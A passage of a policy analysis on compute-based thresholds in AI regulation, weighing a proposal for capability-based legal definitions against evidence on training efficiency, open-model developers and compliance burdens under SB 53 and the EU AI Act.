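In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a 2026 article for the Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado argues that the definitions' fixed thresholds will cover hundreds of models that pose no unusual risk, burdening their developers with audits and reports. Maldonado also argues that efficient training, distillation and long reasoning let dangerous models stay below the thresholds. Maldonado wants Congress to have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation consult companies, develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities, and update it regularly.

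The table offers little evidence that the first half of the argument describes 2026. The over-inclusion Maldonado describes is mostly a forecast, and it would affect companies that spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run. The European rules fit the complaint better, since they may require Ai2 to have a copyright policy, but their open-source exemption removes most of the compliance work.

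The second half is much stronger. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores slightly higher than Grok 4 on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, though the margins of error overlap, and it was trained with about a fiftieth of the compute. SB 53 covers Grok 4 but not V4-Pro. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* ranked Moonshot's open model third in July 2026, behind only the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that model's training compute is probably below 10^26 operations as well. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that DeepSeek's models fell outside SB 53 even though government testers found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American models.

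Better training methods will widen this gap. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* uses a doubling time of 16 months for training efficiency. At that pace, developers could now use about a fifth as many operations to match a model trained with 10^26 operations in October 2023. Epoch AI cites estimates of yearly improvement from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, which over three years would reduce the requirement to between 1.7 × 10^25 and 7 × 10^23 operations. The lower figure is less than Ai2 already uses. A compute threshold low enough to follow the fastest estimate would cover much of the open ecosystem.

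That is an argument for testing capabilities, but Maldonado doesn't say how a small developer would find out whether it was covered. The proposal would be safer if it exempted developers whose own compute fell below a minimum from all testing. A minimum of 10^24 would cover DeepSeek, Moonshot, Apertus and, narrowly, Ai2, but nobody who adapts their models on an ordinary budget. Including two non-profit research groups would be a modest drawback if the only initial duty were to run a standard test.

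### Effects on developers outside the rules

A definition can affect developers it doesn't cover, through their customers, their investors or the companies whose models they use. There is little evidence for this. Brookings expects startups to see an advantage in voluntarily adopting transparency reports and risk assessments as these become normal in procurement, fundraising and acquisitions. It also reports that some venture capital investors worry about higher costs for the companies they fund. But it gives no example of a customer or investor who demanded these documents from an open developer.

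*Thomson* shows a developer doing some of the paperwork without being near the heavier tier. The paper calculates training compute for each stage using the method in the Commission's guidelines. The total for the larger model is 4.6 × 10^23 operations, less than a twentieth of the systemic-risk threshold. Because the project adapted existing models, it might not count as a provider at all. It falls below the one-third test if its base model took more than about 1.4 × 10^24 operations to train. The calculation was probably easy for a team that had already logged its chip-hours, but it would be harder for a volunteer who trained on borrowed machines. The result is useful to anyone who later fine-tunes the model.

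Legal advice also reaches beyond the covered companies. Huxiu published an analysis urging Chinese AI companies to build compliance into all of training and testing, on the theory that regulators will eventually regulate models before release. In Europe, Mätzler reads the first information requests as a sign that the AI Office expects providers to have already checked whether their models count as general-purpose and whether they pose systemic risk. A small publisher has to make the same check to learn that it has almost no obligations. On the American state laws, Crowell & Moring advises only organizations approaching 10^26 operations to begin planning. Sparing developers far below the threshold this work is probably the clearest practical benefit of setting it high.

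In the best-known case of a withheld release, Meta kept the Llama models that process images out of the EU in 2024, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. The license for Llama 3.2's vision models denied rights to people and companies based there. European fine-tuners lost access to an open model because of rules that applied to its publisher. However, the dispute was largely about data protection law, so it is weak evidence of how reporting rules affect releases. No developer is publicly known to have withheld open weights because of SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

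Developers might also shrink their models to stay below a threshold, which Brookings says worries some observers of SB 53. The estimate that puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro just under 10^25 isn't precise enough to show that DeepSeek aimed for that number. Limited compute is a simpler explanation. Interconnects reports that all the Chinese laboratories have far less compute than their American counterparts, which gives them reason to economize whatever the law says.
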